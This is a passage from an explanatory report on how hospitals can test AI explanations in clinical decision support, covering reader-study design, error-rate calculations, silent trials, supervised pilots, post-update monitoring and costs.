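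Before seeing the AI's output, the majority of clinicians were right about six of the ten patients, including all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk patients. The majority disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five of them, correcting four errors and introducing one. By that count, the majority ended up right about nine patients, one more than the network alone.

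This result is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it is very little evidence about the explanations, because the prediction or the confidence score could have caused all five changes. The majority followed one of the two wrong predictions, an over-reliance rate of 50%, but with only two wrong predictions that rate could only have been 0%, 50% or 100%.

Alattal and colleagues also checked whether the clinicians' top three features matched LIME's. Because LIME's results vary between runs, they ran it ten times and counted any feature that reached its top three at least once. A feature with a 10% chance of reaching the top three in any one run would have a 65% chance of being counted ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). A clinician would normally see a single run, so this measure can overstate the agreement they would find on the ward.

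### Why the study needs extra errors

If 20 clinicians each read 30 cases from a model that is 90% accurate, each sees only three wrong predictions. The study then has 540 readings of correct predictions but only 60 of wrong ones, which matter most for safety. If everyone reads the same 30 cases, those 60 readings cover the same three mistakes, and one of them may be unusually easy to spot.

Suppose the true over-reliance rate is 50% and half of the readings come with an explanation. Each condition then has 30 readings of wrong predictions, and the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The explanation could make over-reliance much worse without the study detecting it.

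If half of the 30 cases have wrong predictions, each clinician sees 15 of them, each condition has 150 readings of wrong predictions, and the margin of error shrinks to about 11 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, a study would need about 770 such readings in total. That takes roughly 260 clinicians if each sees three wrong predictions, or about 50 if each sees 15. These figures treat every reading as independent, but readings by the same clinician or of the same case tend to be alike, so the hospital needs a statistician to work out the number for its design.

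The extra errors should be real mistakes that the model made on local patients, because invented errors may come with explanations that are unusually easy or hard to recognize as misleading. Different clinicians should also see different errors.

The extra errors may make clinicians unusually suspicious, so the study may underestimate over-reliance. One way to limit this is to tell clinicians that the model makes mistakes but give them no feedback until the end. Recruiting more clinicians and making the model wrong in a third of the cases may also be a better compromise than making it wrong in half.

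### Why a result from one hospital may not hold at another

The earlier heatmap example showed that an explanation's overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong, so a study that includes more AI errors than normal gives a misleading overall result. Researchers have to report the results for right and wrong predictions separately and then combine them in the proportions expected at the hospital.

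Suppose an explanation adds 3 percentage points to clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right and costs 10 points when it is wrong. If $a$ is the share of predictions that are right, the net effect in percentage points is

$$3a - 10(1-a) = 13a - 10$$

| Share of predictions that are right | Net effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| 90% | +1.7 points |
| 77% | About 0 |
| 70% | −0.9 points |
| 50%, as in a study with extra errors | −3.5 points |

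The explanation breaks even when the model's accuracy is 10/13, or about 77%. Even if clinicians reacted identically at two hospitals, the explanation would help where the model is 90% accurate and make results worse where it is 70% accurate. Neither hospital could use the study's raw figure of −3.5.

The relevant share is that of correct predictions among those staff see, which on a ward are usually the alerts. If only 60% of alerts are right, the net effect is −2.2 points, even if the model is right about 90% of all patients.

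The 3 and the 10 can change too. At a hospital with more junior doctors, or with more convincing explanations for its false alarms, they might be 2 and 15. A smaller hospital could still reasonably start from a large hospital's published study and check the two numbers instead of designing a new study.

Some mistakes do more harm than others, so the hospital should list the types of mistake as well as the total. Three correct decisions to examine a patient sooner may not make up for one missed haemorrhage. The hospital would have good grounds to stop showing explanations if their net effect is negative at its own error rate, or if they cause more of the kinds of mistake that kill patients.

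Reader studies can't show how staff will behave when they have other patients, incomplete notes and responsibility for what happens. The 140 studies that Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* concentrated on diagnostic interpretation, and fewer covered screening and triage or treatment. A hospital buying a ward alert therefore has more reason to run its own study than one buying an X-ray classifier.

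### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the system runs on live patient data, but the staff treating those patients don't see its output. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of local evidence on AI's performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in knowledge, which silent trials could help to fill. For testing explanations, a silent trial also provides the share of correct predictions needed for the calculation above.

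Suppose the ward system produces 200 silent alerts in six weeks and 120 of those patients (60%) deteriorate. The margin of error is about 7 points. In the illustration above, the explanation's net effect would then be between about −3.1 and −1.3 points. Because the whole range is negative, the hospital could switch on the alerts without the explanations.

If the software saves each explanation with its score, the trial can also reveal problems that might not show up in old records. Live data can arrive late or in the wrong order, while researchers have usually cleaned the records they use for testing. Researchers can count how often the reasons change between two alerts for the same patient while her risk stays the same, how often the top reason is an administrative fact, and how often it depends on a value that was missing at the time. The reader study can use false alarms from the trial,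 so it makes sense for the two to overlap.

*The silent trial*, a paper on a model that looks for obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images, lists what such a trial needs, including enough patients to finish in a reasonable time, people who can assess the model, somewhere to store the data, and a clinician who will champion the project and find the money. The paper also illustrates a problem with measuring outcomes. It counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but that decision depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. Similarly, if a nurse notices a ward patient's deterioration on her own and treats it in time, the silent alert will count as false.

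Hospitals have little agreed guidance on running silent trials, in which nobody sees the AI's output. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how researchers run them. The underlying review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, also found relatively little discussion of how people interact with the systems. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because silent trials can't show how people would react to the output.

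### A supervised pilot

In the fifth test, staff on one or two wards use the system for real patients. An experienced clinician reviews all alerts at least once a day and can switch the explanations off. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) calls this a live evaluation because the decisions directly affect patients.

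The DECIDE-AI guideline is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report from small early studies, 17 of them specific to AI. It came out of a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the full checklist, which includes an item on describing the intended users and how the system will fit into the patient's care.

Two of the experts' decisions suit a test of explanations. First, the experts treat clinicians as participants in the study, so researchers should also collect data on them, such as their reasons for not following the AI's advice. Second, they accept that a team may change the system during an early study if it does so safely and reports the change, so a ward could correct a confusing label in the second week.

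DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability. Some of the experts consulted argued that an output can be clinically valuable whether or not anyone can interpret it, and there was no generally accepted way to measure interpretability. Vasey and colleagues attribute the omission to a need for more research rather than a lack of interest. A pilot study can still follow the guideline completely without reporting whether the explanation worked.

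The guideline also makes a comparison group optional, because small studies rarely have enough patients to prove a benefit. But a pilot of an explanation needs one, for the same reason a reader study does. The ward could show explanations in alternate weeks and compare how quickly nurses reach the patient, how many alerts they override and how often they have to phone someone to ask what the screen means.

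The supervising clinician should switch the explanations off if one of them delays treatment or directs it at the wrong problem. The absence of such a case is only weak evidence that the explanations are safe. If 300 alerts pass without serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 1%.

Hospitals can't assume that somebody else has already tested an explanation in clinical use. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers have evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Live tests of explanations are probably even rarer than these evaluations of whole devices, because they need a working device and an extra comparison.

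### After an update

The sixth test is ongoing because vendors change their products. New wording on the screen requires repeating the comprehension questions, and a new attribution method requires starting again with the stability and faithfulness tests.

A retrained model is harder to judge. The hospital can save 200 patient records, run them through the old and new versions, and compare the predictions and the reasons given. If the reasons differ a lot, the hospital can edit the inputs, as with the heatmaps, to help show whether the model itself has changed or only its explanations. The hospital should also recalculate the net effect. In the illustration above, a drop in correct predictions from 85% to 75% turns a gain of 1.05 points into a loss of 0.25, even if every explanation looks the same as before.

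Elangovan and Ting want regulators to make part of this compulsory. They propose that developers name the attribution method when they apply for approval, that monitoring check whether the installed method still matches, and that any change require new validation. This is a sensible minimum, but the record should also include the method's settings, such as the reference group for SHAP.

Gigiu's framework, a November 2025 proposal and not NHS policy, goes further by building explanations into the NHS safety paperwork at five points: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling the risks and monitoring it in use. Monitoring includes regular checks for "drift", meaning that the explanations no longer reflect the reasoning the hospital validated.

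Gigiu gives the example of a simulated system for predicting sepsis. A SHAP analysis suggests that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The team records this in the hazard log as a risk of missing unusual cases and retrains the model on additional data, after which the feature scores look better balanced.

The example shows where each piece of evidence would go, but a team following it could retrain a model just until its explanations look right. This selects for plausible explanations, and the new model may miss just as many patients, so the team also has to check that the new model finds more of the unusual cases. Gigiu treats explanations as supporting evidence, to use alongside tests of performance and bias.

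Monitoring shows that something has changed, but not whether clinicians' decisions have got worse. If the error rate or the reasons have changed substantially, finding out whether they have requires another reader study or a period of closer supervision.

### Cost and workload

One objection is that few hospitals can afford six tests for what may be a minor feature of a product. DECIDE-AI doesn't help with the cost, because the experts dropped two proposed items on health economics, which many of them considered a separate subject.

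Some of the testing takes little of each clinician's time. At about 40 seconds per X-ray, roughly the pace in Kayser's experiment, 50 clinicians would need about 17 hours in total to read 30 X-rays each. Preparing the cases and analysing the results would take much longer, but hospitals that use the same product can share that work and add only their own error rates. A hospital that can't manage even this can leave the explanation out and test only the prediction. It could still show the patient's latest measurements beside the score.

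Testing an explanation doesn't have to delay a useful tool. If the prediction is ready first, clinicians can use it for patients while the explanation is still being tested.

Clinicians have also raised concerns about how long explanations take to read. In the MHRA workshops, they said LIME's charts would take too long to interpret on a busy ward, although the data scientists had found the charts simple. The clinicians found a simplified counterfactual display easier to read but still slow. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which a more structured kind of explanation increased the time people needed by 140%.

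Nicolson and colleagues found no significant slowing from explanations. Participants took 17.2 seconds per image with the prediction alone and 19.6 with the explanation. But the study had only ten participants, and its results are compatible with anything from about 9 seconds faster to 13 seconds slower per image.

A hospital can measure how long staff take to read an explanation, first in the reader study and again in the pilot. It could then hide the explanation behind a button, which would save staff time on most patients. But staff can't use an explanation to catch a wrong prediction if they don't open it, so the pilot should also record how often they press the button and whether they press it more often when the alert is false.
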